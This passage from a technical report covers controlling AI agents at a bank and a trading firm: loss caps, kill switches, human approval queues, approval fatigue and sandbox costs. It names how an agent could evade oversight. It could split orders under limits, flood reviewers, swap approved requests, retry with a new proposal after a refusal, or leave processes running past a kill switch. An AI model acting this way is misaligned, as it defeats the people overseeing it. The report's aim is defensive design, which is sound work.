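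Detection time is the hardest of these numbers to predict. If nobody noticed the problem from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, the first part of the formula would give €6 million. A total cap that only a person can reset limits the loss even if nobody notices. A holding period also helps if the bank can freeze the queue when it stops the agent. With a ten-minute hold, only the corrections from the first 20 minutes, worth about €33,000, would have gone through.

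Tight limits also make the agent less useful. At 20 repairs an hour, the automatic route can handle at most 480 of the 1,600 daily repairs, and clerks have to review the rest. To handle all 1,600 automatically, the bank would have to raise the limit to about 67 an hour, which would increase the maximum loss to roughly €167,000. A bank may accept that larger possible loss to reduce manual review, but it should do so deliberately.

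No formula like this covers leaked data, because the number of records an agent reads doesn't determine the damage. One record might be worthless, while another might expose a politician's debts. The bank can sometimes recall a payment, but it can't recall a stolen record, which thieves can copy and use years later. The repair agent also reads about 1,600 customers' records a day in its normal work, so an attacker could collect them without exceeding any limit. The bank therefore has to reduce what the agent can read and the ways it can send data out.

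### Research, proposals and orders

A trading firm can divide an agent's work in a similar way, into three parts with separate accounts and network segments:

- **Research.** One agent reads news, company reports and prices. It is the most exposed to prompt injection, so it has no access to orders or client accounts. It passes on its findings in fixed fields, such as a company, a forecast and a confidence level.
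- **Order proposal.** A second agent reads those fields and the firm's current positions, and writes proposed orders into a queue. Each proposal names a security, a quantity, a direction and the worst acceptable price.
- **Order entry.** Conventional software without a language model checks each proposal and sends it to the market. Only this software has the passwords and network routes for the exchanges.

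A malicious web page could still lead the research agent to report a false forecast, and the second agent might then propose a bad trade. The separation ensures that the trade must pass the order-entry software's limits.

In the United States, the law requires such limits for brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges and similar venues. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the requirement in 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The table lists the rule's main pre-trade requirements, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), with examples of what each could stop.

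| The firm's controls must | An agent's action that this could stop |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole | A stream of small orders that adds up to a dangerous position |
| Reject orders outside set price or size ranges, singly or over a short period | An order for a million shares instead of a thousand |
| Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Sending an order again after a lost reply |
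| Block securities that the firm or customer is not allowed to trade | Buying shares in a company that the bank is advising on a merger |
| Restrict trading systems to approved people and accounts | An order sent directly by the research agent |

The rule sets no figures, so each firm has to choose its own. It also requires the firm to keep the financial limits under its direct and exclusive control, send trade reports to its surveillance staff immediately, and review the controls every year. It doesn't mention AI, and it doesn't exempt orders proposed by a model.

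A capital limit has to count unfilled orders. Suppose a firm limits its position in one stock to $1 million. It already holds $600,000 of the stock, and the agent has $300,000 of buy orders outstanding. Another $200,000 order would fit within the limit if only the holding counted, but if every order is filled, the firm will own $1.1 million.

In trading, the loss formula needs care with short positions, in which the firm sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later. A share bought for €5,000 can't lose more than €5,000, but a short position can lose more than its original value if the price rises enough.

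The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, still has a separate section on the market access rule. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the report also has new material on AI, including a suggestion that firms may need to track agents' actions and restrict their access to systems.

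### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million in August 2012 because of a faulty program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in detail.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function still present on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how much had been filled and never retested the function.

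On 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check on the orders that left it, such as comparing them with the orders that came in. The account where the unexpected trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software used that limit to control whether orders were sent. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it didn't display the limits or raise an alert. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

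Knight's staff made the fault worse when they tried to repair it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

A firm that runs trading agents should put its limits after the last program that can create, change or split an order. If an agent proposes to buy 10,000 shares and another program splits that into a hundred orders, a limit on the agent's proposal won't catch a fault in the second program.

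Unlike Knight's router, a hostile agent could deliberately evade controls. If it learned the size limit for a single order, it could send a long series of orders just below that limit. Limits on the running total therefore matter even more for agents than they did for Knight.

### What a kill switch has to cut off

Killing the agent's main program is not enough. The agent may have started other programs, scheduled a job for the night or passed work to a helper agent, and its proposals may still be in the queue. For the repair agent, a complete kill switch would do the following, roughly in this order:

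1. **Close the gateway to the agent.** This is the fastest way to stop new actions. The gateway should check a list of stopped agents on every request, because the signature on an existing token remains valid until the token expires.
2. **Freeze the queue.** The commit service stops processing the agent's proposals, including any that it has approved but not yet carried out.
3. **Cancel the agent's access.** The bank disables its accounts in the cloud, on virtual desktops and in old applications. It also has to block temporary credentials that the cloud has already issued.
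4. **Cut the network.** The bank blocks all the agent's traffic and closes connections that are already open, which may survive a change to the firewall rules.
5. **Stop the machines.** The bank saves copies of memory and disks for investigators, then shuts down every sandbox and desktop that the agent used. It also removes scheduled jobs and stops helper agents.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* notes that a monitor attached to one process can miss the processes that it starts. Containers are even harder to trace because Docker's background service creates them at the agent's request, so they appear under that service instead of the agent. A kill switch that follows the agent's process tree could leave them running. Shutting down the whole virtual machine stops everything inside it, but the bank still needs a list of what the agent started elsewhere.

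The switch must work from outside the agent's environment and without the agent's cooperation. Some triggers should be automatic, such as reaching the total cap, because Knight's staff watched the problem grow and still couldn't stop it quickly. The bank can test the switch by having the agent start a background program, a container and a scheduled job, then triggering the switch and checking an hour later that none of them is active.

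Stopping a trading agent can leave the firm exposed if, for example, the agent has bought shares but hasn't yet made the sale that would offset their risk. The order-entry software should cancel the agent's open orders, except those that reduce the firm's exposure, and hand the remaining positions to a trader.

Payments that need repair keep arriving while the agent is off. If a clerk takes five minutes for each one, 1,600 repairs a day require about 133 hours of work, or roughly 18 clerks on full shifts. A bank that has moved those clerks to other jobs will hesitate to switch the agent off. It could keep a smaller team that handles urgent payments first, or fall back on a scripted program that fixes only the simplest address errors. Whoever takes over needs the correction queue, the logs and a login that works without the agent.

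Before the agent returns, the bank should start it in a new sandbox with new credentials and a new session on the model's server. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the server kept internal data from steps that the agent's software had discarded. That data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text no longer appeared in the request. Rebuilding the server's stored data fixed every case.

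## Where people approve what agents do

Human approval means a particular action can't take effect until a person agrees to it. The invented bank's commit service sends corrections to payments above €5,000 to a clerk for approval and carries out the smaller ones without asking anyone. Approval takes staff time on every request and protects the bank only if the person actually checks. Banks therefore need oversight that takes less staff time for most of what an agent does.

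### Before, during or after

| Form of oversight | When the person steps in | What it suits | Payment-repair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before the action takes effect | Valuable actions that are hard to reverse | Correcting and releasing a payment above €5,000 |
| Approval of a batch or plan | Before the first action | Many similar actions that one person can check together | Adding the same country code to 60 payments to one supplier |
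| Supervision | While the agent works | Actions that take effect slowly enough to stop | Small corrections during a ten-minute hold |
| Review afterwards | Once the work is done | Actions that are cheap or easy to reverse | A sample of yesterday's small corrections |

An action can become hard to reverse within minutes. The bank can undo a correction while the payment waits in the queue, but after release it can only ask for the money back. The clerk should therefore decide just before release.

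A batch should be judged by its total value. Sixty payments of €4,000 are each small enough to go through automatically, but together they come to €240,000. The commit service would normally spread them over three hours, and a cap on the total would stop them much sooner. A clerk who approves the whole batch lifts both limits, so the approval should cover a fixed list of payments. Any payment the agent adds later needs a new decision.

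Supervision works only if the person can react before harm is done. Someone watching a virtual desktop can take over from the agent, but nobody can interrupt a trading order that executes in milliseconds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, move towards supervision as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching more closely or giving the agent harder work.

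Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is better at catching repeated errors than single frauds. Suppose the agent makes 480 small corrections a day, one in a hundred is wrong, and a clerk checks 24 of them at random the next morning. The clerk has about a 21% chance of seeing a wrong one on a given day and about a 70% chance over five days. The clerk would probably notice if the agent kept confusing two countries, but would probably miss a single forged correction.

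Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scale for the whole industry in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. In one example, a loan agent pauses for approval before it writes to any system. In another, a trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts on its own but passes anything unusual to a person. Hsu and colleagues warn in the draft that the risk lies in this handover. At the top of the scale, a card-fraud system decides within milliseconds under fixed rules, and people learn of the decision later. The repair agent would sit near the loan agent for large payments and near the card-fraud system for small ones.

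### What isolation takes off the reviewer's desk

A script that empties its own scratch folder needs no approval, because the bank deletes that folder after the session. The bank can let the agent act freely inside a disposable sandbox and ask a person to approve only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already works this way.

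Three companies have published figures on how much this helps:

- Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code.
- Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.
- Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and only 720 would have interrupted a person.

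The companies measured their own products and counted different things, so their percentages aren't comparable. More importantly for a bank, all three percentages come from coding. A coding agent spends much of its time editing files and running tests in its own folder, where a sandbox can contain the damage. The repair agent's three original tools all reach outside its sandbox, so a sandbox alone would remove hardly any of its approval prompts.

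For this agent, most of the reduction in approval prompts has to come from the tool gateway and the commit service. If every tool request needed approval, 1,600 repairs a day would produce 4,800 prompts. Fetching a payment and looking up the customer can go ahead without approval because the gateway restricts both to the payment in the token. That leaves 1,600 prompts, and letting 480 small corrections through automatically reduces the total to 1,120.

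*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order for such rules. Software first refuses everything on a forbidden list, then allows everything on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. At the invented bank, the software would refuse a request to change an account number at the first step, so it would never reach a tired clerk who might approve it.

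### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people who see too many requests begin to approve them without reading them. A high approval rate doesn't prove approval fatigue, because most requests may well be harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of single commands, although many may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have noticed a danger.

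Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the early rate is very low, although the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk approving a real payment, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated reviewer.

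Unhelpful prompts make human approval less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned approvals off or otherwise let everything through. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One prompt was for running a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

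People may not pay more attention to prompts when they see fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for which actions an agent could take, which it couldn't, and which needed a prompt. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task than people using the other designs did, but approved a larger share of them. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. Cutting the number of prompts saves time, but the bank still has to make each remaining one worth reading.

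These measurements come from coding or general computer tasks. A payments clerk might do better, with training, a narrow job and a manager. But Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, while checking an agent's work in finance can take considerable effort.

### How many reviewers, and how long a wait

Suppose the invented bank grows to 200 agents, each making six requests an hour, and a person needs two minutes to check each request properly. The agents would make 1,200 requests an hour, which would take 40 hours to review and fully occupy 40 reviewers. If rules handled nine requests in ten, four reviewers could check the rest.

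Four reviewers are too few in practice because requests arrive unevenly, and a reviewer with no spare time can't catch up after a busy spell. With five, each reviewer receives 24 requests an hour and spends 48 minutes on them, or 80% of the time.

The simplest model of a queue, known as M/M/1, shows how long a request then waits. If requests arrive at an average rate λ and one reviewer can complete them at an average rate μ, the mean time from request to decision is

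*W* = 1 / (μ − λ)

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request can complete 30 an hour. If 24 arrive each hour, *W* is 1/(30 − 24) hours, or ten minutes. The request spends eight of those minutes waiting and two under review.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
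| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |

Going from 24 requests to 27 adds an eighth more work but doubles the delay. A manager who gives reviewers more work because they are idle for a fifth of the day may not expect the delay to grow so much.

In the model, requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and a single reviewer takes them in order without breaks. Review times average two minutes and follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. No request leaves the queue early, and the queue has run long enough to settle. Under these assumptions, about 5% of requests take longer than half an hour.

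Parts of this estimate are too pessimistic. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean would fall from ten minutes to six. If the five reviewers shared one queue instead of having one each, the mean would fall to about three minutes, because no reviewer would be idle while a colleague had a backlog. A shared queue is an easy improvement, so the bank should use one.

The assumption that requests arrive independently is too optimistic. One customer's badly formatted file could cause 60 payments to fail at once, and a single reviewer would need two hours to clear them. A hostile agent could also flood the queue to delay other work or to tire the reviewers before sending the request that matters. The bank should limit how many requests one agent can have waiting.

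The two-minute figure is a guess. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 unpaid volunteers had median decision times between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the screen they used. At 30 seconds each, the 1,200 requests would need only ten fully occupied reviewers. But the screen with the quickest decisions also had the worst ones, with volunteers approving more than half of the unsafe requests. None of the tasks involved checking a payment against a customer's record.

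The repair agent sends 1,120 corrections a day to people for approval. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 37 hours, or roughly five clerks on full shifts, compared with 18 clerks if the agent were switched off. The payment waits for approval, but the agent files its proposal and ends the session.

### Giving the reviewer something to check

An approval screen that shows only "Correct supplier address on payment 4471" gives a clerk almost no information, especially if the agent wrote the sentence. The screen should show the exact change, from an empty country field to GB, with the payment's amount and the beneficiary's account number. It should also show the records of both Newcastle suppliers alongside, so the clerk can compare account numbers and notice if the agent picked the wrong supplier. The commit service should fetch all this from the bank's systems itself, because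 a hostile agent could supply false evidence.

Whether to show the clerk the agent's own explanation is harder to decide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a panel that shows the agent's reasons for an action. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its automated reviewer sees a request, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. People can be persuaded too, and the forged payment note that fooled the agent might also fool the clerk. The bank could hide the explanation until the clerk has looked at the records, and label any text from the payer as unverified.

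Sometimes seeing the exact request isn't enough, because earlier events have made it dangerous. Suppose another agent changed the English supplier's address yesterday after reading a forged email. Today's correction would match the customer's record, so the clerk would also have to know that the record had just changed, and why.

Hossain and colleagues tested ways to show such a history. Volunteers saw one of four screens, and each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set.

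| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked to the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

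Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two screens could plausibly be zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both screens led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30. Even with the best screen, people still approved about one unsafe request in four, so the bank still needs limits.

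### Tying the approval to one request

When the clerk approves the correction to payment 4471, the commit service should record a hash of exactly what the clerk saw: the payment number and its version, the field, the old and new values, the amount and the beneficiary. If the live data do not match that hash just before release, the approval is void. Without this check, an attacker could get approval for a harmless request and then swap in a different one. Hossain and colleagues cite research on this trick under the name "approval laundering".

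Coding tools often let people approve more than one action at a time. In Codex, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI. If someone tired of repeated prompts chose the second option for the repair agent, approving one correction could permit hundreds. The bank should turn off session-wide approval for anything that moves money.

Approvals should also expire. The bank might allow five minutes between the clerk's decision and the release of the payment, since the facts on the screen become less reliable with age. Unanswered requests need a separate limit, long enough to cover the wait in the queue. With a half-hour limit, about one request in 20 would time out in the single-reviewer example. The payment must stay on hold when a request times out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* likewise has the agent pause when nobody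 answers.

A refusal should cover more than the exact request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) observes that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task after someone denies permission. If the clerk refuses GB, the agent might propose AU a minute later, and a different clerk might approve it. The bank can avoid this by taking the payment away from the agent after a refusal. The clerk should also be able to correct a proposal, but the log should show the change as the clerk's own.

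The bank can measure whether its reviewers are paying attention by mixing in false proposals that the commit service will never carry out. If reviewers approve most of them, or decide in two seconds, the approvals aren't protecting anything. Hsu and colleagues likewise say that a bank's claim to have human approval fails if the logs show reviewers accepting proposals reflexively.

### The dispute over human review

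The argument against relying on human approval is that more agents make more requests, and reviewers pay less attention as requests increase. Goss and colleagues warn of rubber-stamping in high-volume work. They suggest that bank staff supervise agents with help from "guardian agents" that watch other agents for anomalies. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company prefers to put fixed limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment instead of depending only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

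Companies that make coding agents have begun to give the remaining approvals to a second model. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, its automated reviewer blocked 89% of them, while human testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six commands that the automated reviewer had missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that, with Cursor's automated reviewer, users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

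Automated reviewers also make mistakes. An earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In those cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having already agreed to it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

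People who keep human approval reply that it should be limited to a few consequential actions. In American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026), security engineers from the car lender Exeter Finance and the food company Tyson describe a rule of "no gate, no action". Their AI assistant can read and summarise security alerts, citing evidence for every claim, but an analyst must approve any response. They report that their teams detected threats 36% faster on average and responded 22% faster, and they attribute the gains to the summaries, not to autonomous action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

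Neither side wants a person to approve every file lookup, and they differ mainly over actions of moderate risk. For large payments, the reply seems stronger. These payments are rare enough to justify several minutes of a clerk's time, and hard enough to recover that a second model's opinion shouldn't be sufficient. The bank can still run an automated reviewer first, with the power to reject a correction but not to approve one.

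A mistaken approval can also cost far more than a mistake on the automatic route, because the €5,000 limit no longer applies. If a clerk approves a forged correction to a €2 million payment, the bank could lose the whole amount. For payments that large, the bank could require two people to check separately. The second person shouldn't know what the first decided, because they may just go along with it.

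## What isolation costs in time and money

A payment that needs a clerk's approval may spend more time waiting for the clerk than the agent spends on all its other work. To see how much of the rest comes from isolation, the bank can add up the parts of a task:

*T* = *s* + *n* × (*m* + *c* + *o*) + *a*

Here *s* is the time to start the sandbox, *n* is the number of steps, *m* is the time for one model call, *c* is the time for one tool call, *o* is the delay that isolation adds to each step, and *a* is the total wait for human approvals.

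Suppose the sandbox takes 2 seconds to start and the agent needs 40 steps, each with 3 seconds for the model, 0.5 for the tool and 0.03 for isolation overhead. Without approvals, the task takes 2 + 40 × 3.53, or about 143 seconds. Isolation accounts for about 3 of those seconds, 2 for the start and 1.2 for the overhead. One approval with a ten-minute wait, the mean for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time, raises the total to about 743 seconds. Eliminating the isolation delay would then shorten the task by less than half a percent.

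The invented bank's repair agent has a much shorter task, which has four steps and takes about 16 seconds. Isolation accounts for 2.1 of those seconds, or 13%, and nearly all of that is start-up time.

The assumed figures are plausible, but real agents vary a lot. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured coding agents that averaged 7 to 36.9 steps and 21.5 to 95.4 seconds, depending on the benchmark. Tools on the local machine took 39% of that time, compared with 14% in the example above. For agents that searched the web, the local share was 10.5%. A sandbox mainly slows local work, so the slowdown depends more on that share than on the length of the task.

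### How long a sandbox takes to start

Two tests compared the main designs on the same hardware.

| Design | Full start of a container | Start and answer one web request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain process, no sandbox | – | 3 ms |
| Docker container | 572 ms | – |
| gVisor | 684 ms | 161 ms |
| Kata Containers | 1,913 ms | – |
| Firecracker | 2,422 ms | 1,055 ms |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | – | 69 ms |

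The first column is from *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) and gives averages of five runs on an eight-core Intel Xeon server with 16 GB of memory. The second is from *Nanvix* (2026) and gives medians of 1,000 runs on a 20-core Xeon server with 32 GB. Neither workload was an agent, and each paper promotes its own design, so the competing systems may have been tuned less carefully. The two Firecracker figures differ partly because Moore and Zenla started a complete container inside the virtual machine, while *Nanvix* started a tiny web server.

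In both tests, gVisor started faster than a virtual machine, but the medians don't show occasional slow starts. In the *Nanvix* test, one gVisor start in a hundred took about 1.2 seconds or more.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a running machine's memory. Restoring one skips the boot, which is why Firecracker needed only 69 milliseconds. But every sandbox restored from the same snapshot begins with identical memory. The bank must keep passwords out of the snapshot and reset the random-number generator after each restore, or two sandboxes could generate the same encryption key.

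Fetching the software often takes longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container whose image held three large Python packages and wasn't yet on the machine. The container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download the layer with the packages over a one-gigabit link and unpack it. A sandbox restored from a snapshot with one of the packages already loaded was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

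Packages can also cause delays after a task has started. In 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent needed new packages after its first step. If a bank lets agents install software from an internal mirror, these installations add time to the task.

Putting different start-up times into the formula, with the other assumptions unchanged, gives these totals:

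| Start-up time | Four-step repair | 40-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 seconds (a sandbox that is already running) | 14 seconds | 141 seconds |
| 2 seconds (the assumption) | 16 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 17.4 seconds (image not on the machine) | 32 seconds | 159 seconds |
| 201 seconds (set-up for a complex test environment) | 215 seconds | 342 seconds |

In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can manage changing workloads, the median set-up time across 1,750 trials was a little over three minutes. That was tolerable because the agents worked for a median of 40 minutes, but it would be far too long for a payment repair.

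Start-up can take a large share of an agent's running time. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 coding tasks run with Claude Code in ordinary containers on a 24-core Intel machine with 128 GB of memory. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, even though the images were already on the machine. Most of the delay came from changing the ownership of files in images of 2.9 to 17.3 GB. None of it came from gVisor or a virtual machine, so weaker isolation wouldn't have shortened it. Smaller images would have, and the repair agent could use one because it needs little more than Python and its three tools.

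### Sandboxes that start in advance

A new sandbox for every session is practical only if agents can get one quickly, as Podala Narasimha argues. A pool of sandboxes started in advance, like Agent Sandbox's, avoids most of the wait, but the bank pays for the unused machines.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) run a service at Amazon that creates ordinary containers for training coding agents. Their paper, *Sandman*, reports that a pool of ready containers cut the typical wait for a sandbox that tests an agent's code from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. But the total processor time reserved for sandboxes rose to 2.46 times its previous level, mostly because of containers that sat idle. The pool kept each unused container for up to 35 minutes. In a simulation, a five-minute limit roughly halved the idle time and still supplied a ready container for at least about 95% of requests.

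The researchers couldn't show that the pool made training faster once a run was under way, and Amazon's service now creates containers on demand by default. The repair agent needs a pool even less, because a pool would save about two seconds on each of 1,600 daily repairs and no one is waiting at a screen for them. A pool makes more sense for an agent that converses with customers or traders.

Hosted services have limits that a bank should check before a busy day. Yan and colleagues first used AgentCore's code tool, which by default then allowed 1,000 sessions at once and let users start 30 sessions a second and close 30 a second. When many of their agents finished together, requests to close sessions reached about 117 a second, including retries, and tasks timed out. If all 1,600 of the bank's failed payments arrived at once, starting their sessions would take 53 seconds, and only 1,000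 could run together. The rest would wait a little longer, which is acceptable for repairs.

### Overhead while the agent works

After start-up, most agents spend their time waiting for the model, and a sandbox doesn't slow the model down. *Caging the Agents* reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection in a healthcare company's deployment, where model calls took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Reading files in sequence took 20–40% longer, but this had little effect on response times because the agents rarely had to wait for a file. Abdollahi and colleagues similarly found that Airlock increased local processing time by a third but total task time by only 7%.

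Isolation slows programs much more when they constantly call on the kernel. In Moore and Zenla's tests, fetching pages from a web server took 220 milliseconds under gVisor and 15 under Docker. Compiling the Linux kernel took at least 1.5 times as long under gVisor or Kata as under Docker. Pure calculation ran at almost the same speed under Docker, gVisor and Kata. It ran at half that speed under Firecracker, probably because the software managing Firecracker used its four processors badly, so that result is weak evidence about microVMs in general.

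Virtual machines can be faster than containers at some tasks. Kata and Firecracker started new processes more quickly than Docker, because a guest kernel can handle that request by itself. A bank with a coding agent that runs thousands of small tests might therefore prefer Kata to gVisor, even though Kata takes longer to start. It should time its own test suite under both, because published tests disagree about how much gVisor slows programs down. *Nanvix* measured a round trip to a web server at 0.39 milliseconds under gVisor and 0.12 milliseconds for a plain process, a ratio of about three, whereas Moore and Zenla found a ratio of nearly fifteen.

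### What the network controls add

Giving each sandbox its own firewall rules can slow its start. At Amazon, creating a container took a median of 2.2 seconds without network rules and 3.7 seconds with rules on both incoming and outgoing traffic. AWS warns that connecting an AgentCore session to a VPC may also slow its start but gives no figure, so a bank would have to measure the delay itself.

An inspecting proxy sets up two encrypted connections instead of one, and the tool gateway adds another stop between the agent and each system. Within one cloud region, this probably adds a few milliseconds to each request, well under the 30 used in the formula. AWS recommends putting an agent's subnets in the same data-centre zones as the systems it uses, which reduces delay and charges for moving data between zones.

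Private endpoints are safer and can also be faster and cheaper. AgentCore regularly fetches a fresh copy of the agent's image from storage. This traffic goes through a NAT gateway, where AWS charges for every gigabyte, unless the VPC has a storage endpoint, which is free.

### Three time scales in finance

The same 16 seconds can be trivial or disqualifying, depending on the work.

| Work | Time available | How many 3-second model calls fit |
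|---|---|---|
| Electronic order handling | Microseconds to milliseconds | None |
| Card-fraud decision | Milliseconds | None |
| Instant euro payment | Ten seconds from start to finish | Three, with no time left for anything else |
| Payment repair and other back-office work | Minutes to hours | Dozens or more |

For the fastest trading, a single model call makes an agent too slow, with or without isolation. Knight Capital's faulty router made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. At that rate, it made about 4,400 trades in the 3 seconds an agent might spend on one model call. Even the quickest call in *Caging the Agents*, at half a second, takes over 4,000 times as long as the plain round trip in the *Nanvix* test. A smaller model on the firm's own hardware would answer faster, but not thousands of times faster.

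The delay from isolation does matter for the conventional software on this path. Firecracker doubled the round trip in the *Nanvix* test, from 0.12 milliseconds to 0.24. A payments clerk wouldn't notice the difference, but it could make a trading firm lose its place in the queue at an exchange. Such a firm can instead run its order-entry software on a dedicated physical machine, where it shares no kernel with the agents and avoids the delay of a virtual machine.

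An agent seems barely fast enough, on average, to meet the ten-second deadline for instant payments. With a sandbox already running, two steps take about 7 seconds, which leaves 3 for everything else. If the model is busy and one call takes 8 seconds instead of 3, the payment misses its deadline, and customers will notice even if this happens to only one payment in a hundred. A conventional program should therefore make the decision. The agent can investigate the payments that the program rejects, since those no longer have a deadline of a few seconds.

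### Working beside the order path

An agent that is too slow to handle orders can still prepare the rules that faster software follows. Before the market opens, it could read company announcements and propose a list of stocks to avoid. The order-entry software would load the approved list and check each order against it in microseconds. During the day, the agent could look into rejected orders or draft an explanation of an unusual loss. After the close, it could compare the firm's trades with its brokers' records.

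In some of these jobs, one changed setting can affect thousands of orders before the agent takes its next step. The firm should therefore treat a change to a setting like any other write to a core system. It can let the agent tighten limits without approval, for example by adding a stock to the blocked list, but require a trader's approval to loosen them. Tightening can also do harm, since a hijacked agent could stop the firm from trading by blocking every stock. The pre-trade limits must stay in place whatever the agent proposes.

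The agent also acts on out-of-date information. If it reads a price and then takes four steps, the price is at least 14 seconds old when the proposal arrives, and a ten-minute wait for approval makes that price useless in a moving market. Each proposal should carry an expiry time, and the order-entry software should check the current price before using the proposal.

### Paying for machines that wait

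Agents use computers inefficiently because they keep memory and processors reserved while waiting for the model to respond. At Amazon, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model. A sample of 198 sandboxes used on average 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory that users had requested.

Reserving less memory for each agent is risky because agents' needs rise suddenly. Zheng and colleagues found that a coding agent used about 185 MB at first and up to 4 GB while it ran tests, with most bursts lasting a second or two. If the bank reserves 4 GB for each agent, a machine with 128 GB can hold only 32 agents. If it reserves much less, the kernel may kill an agent during a burst, and the agent's work is lost.

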